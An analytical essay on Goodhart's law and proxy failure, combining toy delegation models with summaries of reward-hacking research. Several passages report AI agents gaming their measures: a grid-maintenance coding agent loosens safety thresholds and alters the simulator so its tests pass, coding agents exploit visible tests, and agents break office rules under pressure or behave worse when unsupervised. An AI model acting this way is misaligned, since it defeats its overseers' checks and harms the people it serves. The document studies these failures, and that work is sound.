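*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results for both cases, assuming the error is independent of true value. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher scores raises expected true value without limit. For example, if true value and error follow the same normal distribution, then on average about half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean comes from true value.

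If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the school selects more strictly, the expected true value of the plans it picks eventually returns to the average for unselected plans. A plan with an extremely high score is then almost certainly an ordinary plan with a very large error. On average, the school does no better and no worse than if it had picked plans at random.

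The gains can disappear early. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors that follow a heavy-tailed power law. As selection becomes stricter, expected true value rises at first and then falls sharply towards one half. By the paper's rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, a school whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 with true value should select at least the top 49% of plans. To select only the top 1% safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995.

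The penalty that developers use to keep a language model close to its original behaviour also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then get an extremely high average score, with almost no penalty, by very occasionally giving a hugely overrated answer and otherwise behaving as before. Such a model is no more useful than the original. When they examined two open reward models, which score another model's answers, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Errors that are light-tailed and independent of true utility should not make true utility fall, yet other researchers had seen it fall when they optimised against such models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent.

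Omission produces this kind of dependence. If the proxy is x and true utility is x + y, where y is curiosity, the error in the proxy is −y. This error is largest when curiosity is lowest, and the agent can increase it by cutting curiosity.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies errors that depend on true utility. If the error and true utility are jointly normal and true utility has the larger variance, selecting for higher scores still raises true utility without limit. This can reverse when the error has the larger variance. For example, if true utility has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, true utility falls by an average of a quarter of a point for each point gained on the proxy. This would happen in the school if each extra point of test skills came with a loss of 1.25 points of curiosity. If the trade-off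 is steep enough, selection can therefore do unlimited harm even without heavy tails.

When the error has heavy tails, its dependence on true utility can be much subtler. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true utility, but has a thicker tail where true utility is lower. Selecting for ever higher scores then lowers expected true utility without limit.

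### What remains of the argument

Neth's argument holds in a conditional form. An agent that fully maximises an incomplete proxy leaves the principal worse off than under the status quo if two conditions are met. First, the agent can always gain on the proxy by lowering any omitted attribute that is still above its floor. Second, every outcome with all the omitted attributes at their floors is worse for the principal than the status quo. This conclusion doesn't require unlimited losses, additive utility or heavy-tailed errors. The stronger claim that the harm has no limit requires a true utility with no lower limit and omitted attributes that can fall indefinitely.

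Even the conditional conclusion is only about where the agent ends up. Neth notes that predicting how soon true utility will fall requires further assumptions about the agent's path. An agent that first fills the school's unused hours with drill raises true utility before lowering it, while one that starts by replacing discussion with drill lowers it immediately.

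## When an omission amounts to a shift, and when it does not

Some omissions amount to a shift in the agent's ideal point, which economists' model of delegation already covers, but others do not. The argument for treating a teacher who cares only about test scores as just another biased agent is that any agent that maximises something has an outcome it likes best, and its bias is by definition the distance from that outcome to the principal's favourite. This argument fails for some omissions because the distance depends on the agent's circumstances as well as its goal.

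### An omission that is exactly a shift

Suppose a teacher's only aim in setting homework is to teach the material. The best amount for this, φ, varies from class to class, and only she knows it. Homework also takes up the pupils' evenings, which matter to the school and not to her. If each extra unit of homework costs 2b in lost evenings, true utility is

−(a − φ)² − 2ba,

and her proxy is −(a − φ)². The pupils' evenings are an omitted attribute.

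She sets a = φ. Completing the square shows what the school would set:

−(a − φ)² − 2ba = −(a − (φ − b))² + b² − 2bφ.

The last two terms don't depend on a, so they don't affect which action is best, and the school's ideal point is θ = φ − b. The school's payoff is then −(a − θ)² plus a term independent of a, and the teacher's is −(a − θ − b)². These are the payoffs in the standard delegation model. The teacher overshoots by b with every class, which lowers the school's payoff by b². If b is 0.1, she behaves like the teacher who likes homework and sets ten minutes too much of it. The results about caps and advice also apply to her, as long as the school's ideal points are distributed as those results assume.

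The translation also works in reverse. Any agent with a constant bias b makes the same choices as one that shares the principal's objective but ignores a cost of 2b per unit of action, or one that counts a benefit the principal doesn't, like the financial adviser on commission. Jia's examples are elected officials tempted to overspend and governments with protectionist reasons to set tariffs too high. One could describe the official as ignoring the burden on future taxpayers or as enjoying the credit for new projects. If the cost or benefit is proportional to the spending, the two descriptions predict the same behaviour.

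Theorem 1, under which omitted attributes fall to their minimums, assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always makes room for more of something the proxy includes. It therefore doesn't apply to this teacher. She takes time from the pupils' evenings only until homework reaches φ, because homework beyond that point would teach the material less well and so wouldn't help her proxy.

The school can still lose a lot from the omission even though she stops. If b is 0.5, a class that should get 20 minutes gets 70, and the school loses 0.25. If the school's ideal points are spread evenly between 0 and 100 minutes, that is three times what it would lose on average by setting 50 minutes for every class.

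### When the bias varies with the state

The shift was constant because the side effect grew in proportion to the homework. Suppose instead that tiredness builds up, so that the side effect is ka². True utility is then −(a − φ)² − ka², which is highest at φ/(1 + k). The teacher still sets φ, so her bias is

φ − φ/(1 + k) = φk/(1 + k),

and the school loses φ²k²/(1 + k).

With k = 0.25, a class that would learn most from 50 minutes should get 40, so the teacher's bias is 10 minutes. For a class that would learn most from 100 minutes, her bias is 20. The losses are 0.0125 and 0.05, a quarter larger than the squared biases, because extra homework now both reduces learning and tires the pupils.

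A cap works much better on this teacher than on one with a constant bias. If the school's ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 100 minutes, her bias rises from 0 to 25 minutes. The reasoning that gave a best cap of 1 − b for a constant bias now gives (1 + k)/(1 + 2k), or 83 minutes. This cap reduces the school's expected loss by 56%. For a teacher with a constant bias of 12.5 minutes, which is the same average, the best cap reduces the loss by only 17%. A cap works better on the growing bias because it restrains the agent in high states, where that bias is largest.

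He and colleagues extend their worst-case analysis to biases of the form b₀ + βθ. The tiredness example is the case where b₀ is zero and β equals k. Against a constant bias, the principal leaves a gap above the default action to prevent small overshoots in low states. If the bias starts at zero and grows with the state, she no longer needs the gap, because the agent hardly overshoots in low states. She lets the agent choose freely up to a cap that she draws at random.

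The principal may not know how the side effect grows. He and colleagues give a rule for a principal who knows only an upper bound on the agent's bias, and they prove that it remains optimal even when the bias depends on the state in a way she cannot predict. So a principal can sometimes handle an omission without knowing what is missing, provided she can bound how far it moves the agent's ideal point.

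The school may not discover that limit from experience alone. In general, if the side effect is s(a), the bias is half the rate at which s is rising at the school's ideal point. Suppose homework doesn't affect sleep up to 60 minutes a night, but beyond that the harm rises by 0.4 per unit. The teacher then agrees with the school about every class that learns best from an hour or less. She sets 10 minutes too much for a class that learns best from 70 minutes, and 20 minutes too much for one that learns best from 90. A school that had seen her only with classes of the first kind would conclude that she had no bias.

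### When the agent's ideal point is at the edge of its reach

In all these examples, the proxy peaks at φ, but the proxy x in the example of test skills and curiosity has no peak. More x is always better for the agent, so its best outcome is the one with the highest x it can achieve.

The school's best outcome is 3.32 for both attributes, whether the floor of curiosity is 0 or −10. The agent ends at the floor in both cases, so y is 3.3 points below what the school wants when the floor is 0 and 13.3 points below when it is −10. If we call this distance a bias in y, the bias grows by 10 points although the agent's goal is the same.

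One can still calculate the distance in each case, but unlike b in the delegation model, it does not predict what the agent will do under new conditions. A school that learns b from one class can predict what the teacher will do with another class, or under a cap it has never tried. In the example of test skills and curiosity, the school would have to work out where the agent will end up before it could calculate the distance. If it had measured −3.3 and used that to predict the agent's behaviour at the lower floor, it would have been wrong by ten points.

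If curiosity had no lower bound, the agent could always raise x a little further. Its goal would then have no best outcome, contrary to the premise that every goal has one, so there would be no ideal point from which to measure a bias.

### From indifference to opposition

The proxy x gives the agent no reason to dislike curiosity. Omission by itself makes the agent indifferent between outcomes with the same x, however much they differ in y.

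Competition for resources turns this indifference into opposition. If the agent uses all 20 hours of lessons, then

x = log₂(20 − 2^y),

which falls whenever y rises. Once no hours are idle, an agent that cares only about test skills makes the same choices as one that wants as little curiosity as possible.

The opposition never ends, though it weakens as curiosity falls, because each further point of curiosity given up frees less lesson time. The teacher who ignores the pupils' evenings also gains less from each extra minute, but for her the gain from another minute reaches zero at φ and would be negative beyond it.

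Without the competition, the same omission does no harm. Suppose the timetable reserves ten hours for drill and ten for curiosity, and nobody can move hours between them. If a school starts at 3 on both attributes, x rises to 3.32 and true utility rises from 6 to 6.32. The agent could cut the hours for curiosity but would gain nothing by doing so.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result of this kind. If the agent must keep every omitted attribute at its status quo level, and its proxy is true utility with those attributes held fixed, then every gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the school example, the agent could use only the four idle hours, but the school would still get about 90% of the possible improvement, even though the agent gives curiosity no weight.

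An agent that is indifferent to curiosity can still damage it, because it has no reason to avoid actions that do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's basic model allows an agent to destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute while gaining almost nothing on its proxy. The principal can do no better than to switch such an agent off at once. To exclude this case, they add the assumption that the agent is efficient, meaning that it changes attributes no more than it needs to for the proxy value it achieves. The example of the school with the fixed timetable needs the same assumption.

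It also depends on the timetable staying fixed. If the agent can persuade a colleague to swap lessons, or can save money on discussion and spend it on tutors for drill, it can again get more of one attribute by giving up some of the other. This is common, because money saved on almost anything can be spent on almost anything else.

### Proxies with a target

Competition produces opposition only while the agent has a use for what it takes. Neth notes that the proof of Theorem 1 requires the proxy to be strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. A proxy with a target doesn't meet this requirement.

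Suppose the agent's task is to bring test skills to 3.5, and it gains nothing by going further. This takes 11.3 of the 20 hours. The remaining 8.7 hours are more than the 8 that curiosity gets in the status quo, so an efficient agent leaves curiosity at 3, and true utility rises to 6.5. The result is the same however low the floor is.

A more demanding target does more harm. Reaching test skills of 4.2 takes 18.4 hours, which limits curiosity to at most 0.7 and lowers true utility to about 4.9. This is proxy failure, but the agent still stops at its target, and lowering the floor from 0 to −100 makes no difference. A target of 4.33 is out of reach even with all 20 hours, so an agent that tries to get as close as possible behaves exactly like one that maximises x.

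The wording of the target matters too. Suppose the agent can't be sure how much its pupils have learned, and maximises the probability that x is at least 3.5. If every extra hour of drill makes success slightly more likely, the agent will keep adding hours and will again take them from curiosity.

Unlike a constant shift, a fixed target also keeps the agent from adjusting its goal to what it knows, although using that knowledge was the reason for delegating. The teacher who ignores the pupils' evenings still sets more homework for a class that needs more, because φ varies with the class. An agent with a fixed target brings every class to the same level.

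### How much harm a small disagreement can do

A small b always causes a small loss, and halving b cuts the loss by three quarters. Omitting a small side effect of the form ka² is just as harmless. If k is 0.01 and φ is 1, the school loses about 0.0001.

Leaving out an attribute that the principal hardly cares about may be less safe than it seems. Suppose true utility is x + 0.01y, so a point of curiosity (y) is worth a hundredth of a point of test skills (x). The proxy is still x.

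| Floor of y | Best possible true utility | True utility under the agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 0 |
| −10 | 4.28 | 4.22 | 0.06 |
| −100 | 4.28 | 3.32 | 0.96 |
| −1000 | 4.28 | −5.68 | 9.96 |

With the floor at 0, the school itself would keep curiosity at its minimum, so the omission causes no loss. With the floor at −1000, the loss is about 10. For any given floor, the loss shrinks towards zero as the weight does. But however small the weight is, a low enough floor makes the loss large.

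The principal's loss is small if the proxy is close to true utility at every outcome the agent can reach. If the two never differ by more than ε, the true utility of the agent's choice is at most 2ε below that of the principal's favourite outcome, because the agent's choice scores at least as high on the proxy. A small shift meets this condition when the range of actions is limited, because the two parties' payoffs are then close for every action. The omission in the table does not meet it at low floors. The proxy and true utility differ by 0.01 times the size of y, which is 10 points at the outcome the agent chooses when the floor is −1000.

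An agent can agree with people about most outcomes and still choose the worst one. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an AI agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9 to the people in charge, diverting only one is worth 0.7 or 0.4, and diverting both causes a crash, which is worth 0. An agent that shared the first three values but valued the crash at 1 would cause the crash. Describing the difference between a crash and two trains going straight as the agent's bias would hide its agreement with people about the other three outcomes.

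Cross and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in a continuous world with any number of dimensions. However close to true utility a designer requires the proxy to be, and however small the share of outcomes she exempts, some proxy will pass her test and still peak at the worst possible outcome. The proof constructs one by adding a very narrow spike to true utility at that outcome, along with some smaller changes. They acknowledge that this does not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

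The loss can also jump as a disagreement grows. The assistant that kept a traveller on the train to her resort did so because it valued a day on the train at +1, when the true value was −1. If it had valued the day at 0.19, it would have taken her to the resort as often as possible, which is what she wanted. At 0.20, it would keep her on the train forever, and she would lose about 1.2 points a day. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, can cause this if the resort is good enough and the chances to return to it are rare enough.

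They explain the jump geometrically. The assistant in effect chooses how the traveller divides her time in the long run, and the possible divisions form a triangle. The best division for a given objective is normally at a corner, so a slight change in the objective can move the best division to a distant corner. In the school example, the limit on what the agent can achieve is a smooth curve, so a slight change in the weights moves the agent only slightly along it.

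Even on a smooth curve, giving an attribute very little weight differs from giving it none. Suppose true utility is again x + y, curiosity has no floor, and the proxy is x + wy. Each time a small w is halved, the school loses about one more point. The loss is therefore finite for any positive w (17.9 points when w is one in a million), but it has no limit when w is zero.

### What the principal can know in advance

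To handle a constant shift, the principal needs to learn one number, which she can do by comparing the agent's choice with her own ideal in a single state. An agent is much harder to predict if its proxy omits an attribute and it always wants more of the others. She has to know which attribute the proxy omits, how low that attribute can fall, and how much the agent can gain by lowering it.

Watching the attribute she can measure may not help. Test skills end only 0.07 higher when the floor of curiosity is −10 instead of 0, so a school that saw only test results would see almost no difference.

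In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The risk of a catastrophic blackout rises while both measures look good.

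An operator who had thought of these two tricks could have ruled them out. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch an objective against a particular failure once they have identified it. But there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

The table compares a constant shift with two kinds of omission.

| | Constant shift | Omission, proxy with a peak or target within reach | Omission, proxy that always rises with more resources |
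|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a stopping point? | Yes, at θ + b | Yes, at the peak or target | Only where the agent's reach ends |
| Does the gap depend on reach? | No | No, while the peak or target stays within reach | Yes |
| Is the loss continuous in the size of the disagreement? | Yes, it is b² | Yes for smooth side effects such as ka² | It can jump, and even a tiny omitted weight can cause a large loss if the floor is low enough |
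| Can the principal know the gap in advance? | Yes, once she has learned b | Yes, if she knows the side effect and how it grows | Only if she knows what is missing, how far it can fall and what the agent gains by lowering it |

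## What happens as the agent becomes more capable

The two models have different implications for whether a principal should want a more capable agent. Suppose the homework teacher can only estimate how much each class needs. She sets her estimate plus her bias b, so the school's expected loss is b² + v, where v is the average squared error of her estimates. With b = 0.1, the loss is 0.093 if she knows nothing about her classes, slightly more than the 0.083 the school would lose by setting 50 minutes for everyone. Halving her squared error reduces the loss to 0.052, and perfect information reduces it to 0.01. With a constant shift, better information always helps the principal, but it can't reduce the loss below b².

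An agent that cares only about test skills also starts by helping. If it can fill the four idle hours in the timetable but can't take time from discussion, true utility rises from 6 to 6.58. If it can also take one hour from discussion, true utility ends at 6.51. If it can take four hours, true utility ends at 6, and if it can take seven, it ends at 4.25. Each of these agents can change more of the timetable than the one before and scores higher on its proxy.

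By contrast, if the measure is only noisy, with light-tailed errors that are independent of true utility, pursuing it harder should never reduce true utility.

Researchers use "reward hacking" for several results that are distinct in these models. In some, the proxy rises faster than true utility, which only leaves a gap between them. In others, true utility peaks and then declines, sometimes ending below the status quo, which is proxy failure. A gap alone is weak evidence that the proxy omits something that matters, since a shifted ideal point or a noisy measure can also produce one.

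### Optimising an imitation of human judgement

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too strongly for these scores. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and tested smaller reward models on those labels to imitate it. The smaller models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

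They then optimised a language model against these imitations in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one the imitation scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce higher-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method moved the model's answers from the original ones, using a distance d. This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

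With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Setting the original model's score to zero, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the imitation. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with a new experiment that went up to 60,000.

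The proxy in this experiment was an imperfect imitation of the gold model. Its training labels contained no random error, because they always favoured the answer the gold model scored higher, and nobody chose an attribute to leave out. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, well-behaved noise would have made the gold score rise more slowly but never fall. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those on which the proxy had trained. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy might have learned to reward length and then given high scores to answers that were far too long. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since a reward model can fail to depend on features that matter.

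Larger proxies gave better results, but a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result counts against a simple rule that a more capable agent exploits the same proxy more.

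The curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much it helped to increase the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and imitations with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest imitation, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but both curves are very flat. In the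 theoretical model behind the formula, when every comparison is relevant to every question, 500 times as much data raises the upper limit on the gain by only 37%. The same pattern appeared when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

These results concern errors in learning, which more data reduces, even if slowly. If labellers never consider some attribute, collecting more of their labels won't add it to the reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people want.

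### Proxies that researchers wrote by hand

Researchers can test omission more directly if they write both the true objective and the proxy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this with nine proxies in simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak and diabetes treatment, and in the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true objective. They varied the agents' capabilities, mostly by changing the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

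True reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true objective depended on average journey time, but the proxy used average speed. With a small network, the agent merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. With a network above a certain size, it stopped its car on the slip road and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

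The COVID proxy is the clearest example of an omitted attribute. The true objective balanced public health, the economy and political cost, and the proxy omitted political cost. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the political cost was high. Pan and colleagues also gave the agent better information by testing more of the population. The proxy score stayed about the same and true reward fell slightly, whereas under a constant shift better information should have raised true reward.

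The type of error in the proxy seemed to matter. Four of the proxies valued the right things but gave one of them the wrong weight, and true reward fell with only one of these. Another four replaced or dropped part of the true objective, and true reward fell with three of them. It also fell with the remaining proxy, which measured traffic speed on only part of the road. This fits the theoretical result that a wrong weight usually does less harm than an omission, though nine cases chosen by the researchers can't show how often either occurs.

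The exception among the replaced objectives was the game Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded the pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible and the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. This resembles the case in which pupils can't learn the tested skills without some curiosity.

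The answer can also depend on which capability grows. One Riverraid proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. Pan and colleagues list it among the cases where true reward did not fall, but when they trained an agent on this kind of proxy for longer, true reward first rose with the proxy and then declined.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often pursuing a proxy harder makes true reward peak and then fall. They randomly generated small artificial problems, varying the number of situations and actions, how far ahead the agent looked and how hard it optimised. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

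We can learn little about omissions from this percentage. Each proxy blended the true reward function with another random one, so it typically contained every consideration, with some distorted and irrelevant ones added. Any fall from the peak counted, even if the agent still did better than at the start. The percentage would also change with the mix of problems. The paper's explanation for the falls applies more generally, including to the traveller's assistant. A proxy that differs enough from the true reward can send the agent to a different corner of the set of possible plans. Karwowski and colleagues also found milder falls when the agent was short-sighted, which suggests that planning further ahead can make an imperfect proxy more dangerous.

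### Comparing the result with the status quo

Most of these experiments don't show whether the principal would have been better off without the agent. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds that comparison into its definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving, such as driving like a typical human. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with true reward in the situations that arise under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy leaves true reward lower than under the base policy. If the base policy is the status quo, reward hacking in this sense is proxy failure.

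They trained agents in five settings, with these results for true reward. Each row has its own scale, and higher numbers are better.

| Setting | How the proxy differs from true reward | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed replaces journey time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
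| Diabetes (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | A small reward model stands in for a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The proxy led to failure in all five settings, including the pandemic simulation, where it explicitly omits part of what matters. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose settings where earlier researchers had already seen reward hacking, so the failures show that reward hacking can be severe, not that it is typical.

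The diabetes example also shows that whether a measure is a proxy depends on whose goals are being considered. Pan and colleagues had used the same kind of simulation with the roles reversed. Their agent minimised the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient who couldn't afford much insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after accounting for avoided hospital visits.

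Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the chatbot on the "true" reward, which came from a larger reward model, because they found that a model could exploit that reward model too if it optimised hard enough. The "true" reward in that row is therefore also a proxy.

They also prove how far an agent can depart from the base policy before the correlation stops being useful. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and let G be the agent's gain on the proxy, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

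(1/r)(G − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where χ² measures how much the agent has changed the mix of situations and actions. If χ² is 4 and r is 0.9, any proxy gain above 0.87 guarantees an improvement in true reward. If r is only 0.5, the gain has to exceed 1.73. The guarantee disappears if the agent does something that never happens under the base policy, however strong the correlation was.

In their experiments, penalising this kind of change let agents improve on the base policy in every setting, but the improvement was much smaller in the pandemic simulation than elsewhere. The best penalised agent there gained about a fifth of what training on the true reward would have gained, compared with more than four fifths for traffic and diabetes. A penalty can limit the harm an agent does to political support, but the reward the agent is trained on still omits political support.

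### Language models whose reward leaves something out

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran similar tests on language models, which moved around small grids described in text. In one grid, a short cut crosses a forbidden area. The model loses reward for taking it only if a supervisor is present, while a hidden safety score also counts the violations that nobody sees. The reward here omits one attribute, good behaviour without supervision.

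The researchers trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the two successful training runs reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. At 14 billion, the runs reached about 40 and 25, although the researchers ended them early. Training on the incomplete reward left a gap of about 15 at both sizes, but the larger model also had a higher hidden score. All the models had performed near the bottom of the scale before training, and these figures show no fall below that starting point.

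In another grid, the models were supposed to complete laps of a track and received reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth over one arrow, earning a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model that completed laps without special training earned a reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Because the rewards were almost the same, the trained models had little to gain from harming the true objective. They had settled on the first strategy that worked, which Çağatan and Zhao call a failure of exploration. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor finer feedback on individual steps fixed it.

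El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied an omission closer to commercial practice. They trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The training signal was which of two messages a simulated audience preferred, so truthfulness counted only if the audience cared about it. They still instructed the models to be truthful.

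Harmful content became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original version. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 189%, but only from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Harm did not always increase with success. The other model's disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although the audience preferred its posts more often than before. In another case, misleading sales claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while the model's success with buyers hardly changed. El and Zou did not combine popularity and honesty into one measure of true utility, so their figures show that an omitted attribute got worse, usually from a low level, but not whether the principal lost overall.

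With coding agents, researchers can vary capability and task size separately. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined the features as real users would. The visible tests therefore omitted how the features work together, though the written specification mentioned it.

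All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between visible and hidden pass rates shrank as capability rose, contrary to the simple prediction that better optimisers drift further from the goal. But the gap grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of results, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, with a lot of variation between tasks. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap.

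Some agents clearly exploited the tests. One wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised answers. But a weak agent that honestly tries but fails to make its features work together also passes the visible tests and not the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, so part of the improvement in stronger models may just be greater competence. Since every agent began with unfinished code, even one with a large gap between its visible and hidden test scores usually left the user with more working software than before.

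Exploiting a test on purpose also takes some competence. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in one test environment, visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, along with the ability to predict what the automatic evaluator would accept. As an agent becomes more capable, it can therefore make fewer mistakes through incompetence but start to exploit the test.

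### Acting on considerations that the instructions omit

Theorem 1 describes an agent that gives the omitted attribute no weight. But a language model has learned from human writing and earlier training, so its objective may contain much more than its current instructions or latest reward.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested this in 97 simulated office tasks. In each one, the agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule, such as one that requires two signatures before a payment. The rule appeared in the user's instructions in one version and only in an internal document in another. To vary how hard the agents pursued the task, the researchers told them in half of the runs not to stop until they had finished, and sent them back to work if they stopped early.

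On average, the 12 models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user had stated it and in 32.2% when it appeared only in the document. Pressure to finish raised these figures to 8.5% and 43.6%. The agents nearly always knew about the rule. Under pressure, 98.3% of violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, and in most of the cases the researchers examined, the agent had written the rule down.

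The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Under pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke the document rules in 89.7% of runs, and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%. Without pressure, half of the models broke them in at most 6.2% of runs. These models gave considerable weight to something their instructions had left out, and stopped with the task unfinished. Pressure still raised the rate of violations in most models, as the omission model predicts. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate, for example, rose from 5.7% to 14.4%.

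The experiment doesn't reveal what each model's training rewarded, so the agents that broke the rules may have learned to care only about finishing, or they may have cared about the rules as well, but too little. The difference affects how much harm is possible. In the school example, even a hundredth of the correct weight on curiosity put a limit on the loss.

### Do economists' models rule out a catastrophe?

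Economists have studied conflicts of interest between principals and agents for decades, and most of their models predict moderate losses. The economist Robin Hanson argues that this is strong evidence against a scenario described by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In the first part of Christiano's scenario, machine learning makes society much better at achieving whatever it can measure. The measures gradually diverge from what people want, causing a slow catastrophe. In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence for themselves, and these eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

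Hanson's argument is about agency rents, which are what an agent gains from its position beyond the minimum needed to employ it. He reads Christiano as predicting that AI systems' rents will grow so large that people become worse off in absolute terms, and he sees nothing in the economic literature to support rents of that size.

Christiano replies that his scenario requires only ordinary rents. As AI systems accumulate these rents, people could keep getting richer while their share of influence over the future shrinks. He compares this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off unless it leads to conflict. People would be worse off in absolute terms if they had to fight AI systems that had grown powerful this way.

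Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature to see what it implies about this dispute. They conclude that the literature is consistent with AI agents earning some rents but doesn't cover what the agents would do with them. It also gives no simple answer about how capability affects rents, which tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor but fall with competition. Competition among AI systems could be intense, because copying a program is much easier than training another expert.

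Carlier and Davidson find the literature even less informative about accidents, in which a system pursues its goal in a disastrous way that its designers did not foresee. Nearly all principal–agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out such surprises. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which a principal rewards an outcome without realising that the agent can achieve it by harmful means. He suggested that economists may pay this case little attention because the conclusion is so obvious. Despite an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

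Even if the agent's gains are limited, the principal's losses may not be. When a rent is a payment from the principal to the agent, she loses as much as it gains. But if the agent destroys something it gives no weight to, as in the school example, she can lose many times more than it gains.

A better argument for Hanson's side is that the principal can refuse. In the standard models, she turns down any arrangement she expects to leave her worse off than having no agent, so she doesn't knowingly accept proxy failure. This is reassuring when people can see the harm and stop using the system, but much less so when the harm is to an attribute nobody observes, or becomes visible only when it is too late to reverse.

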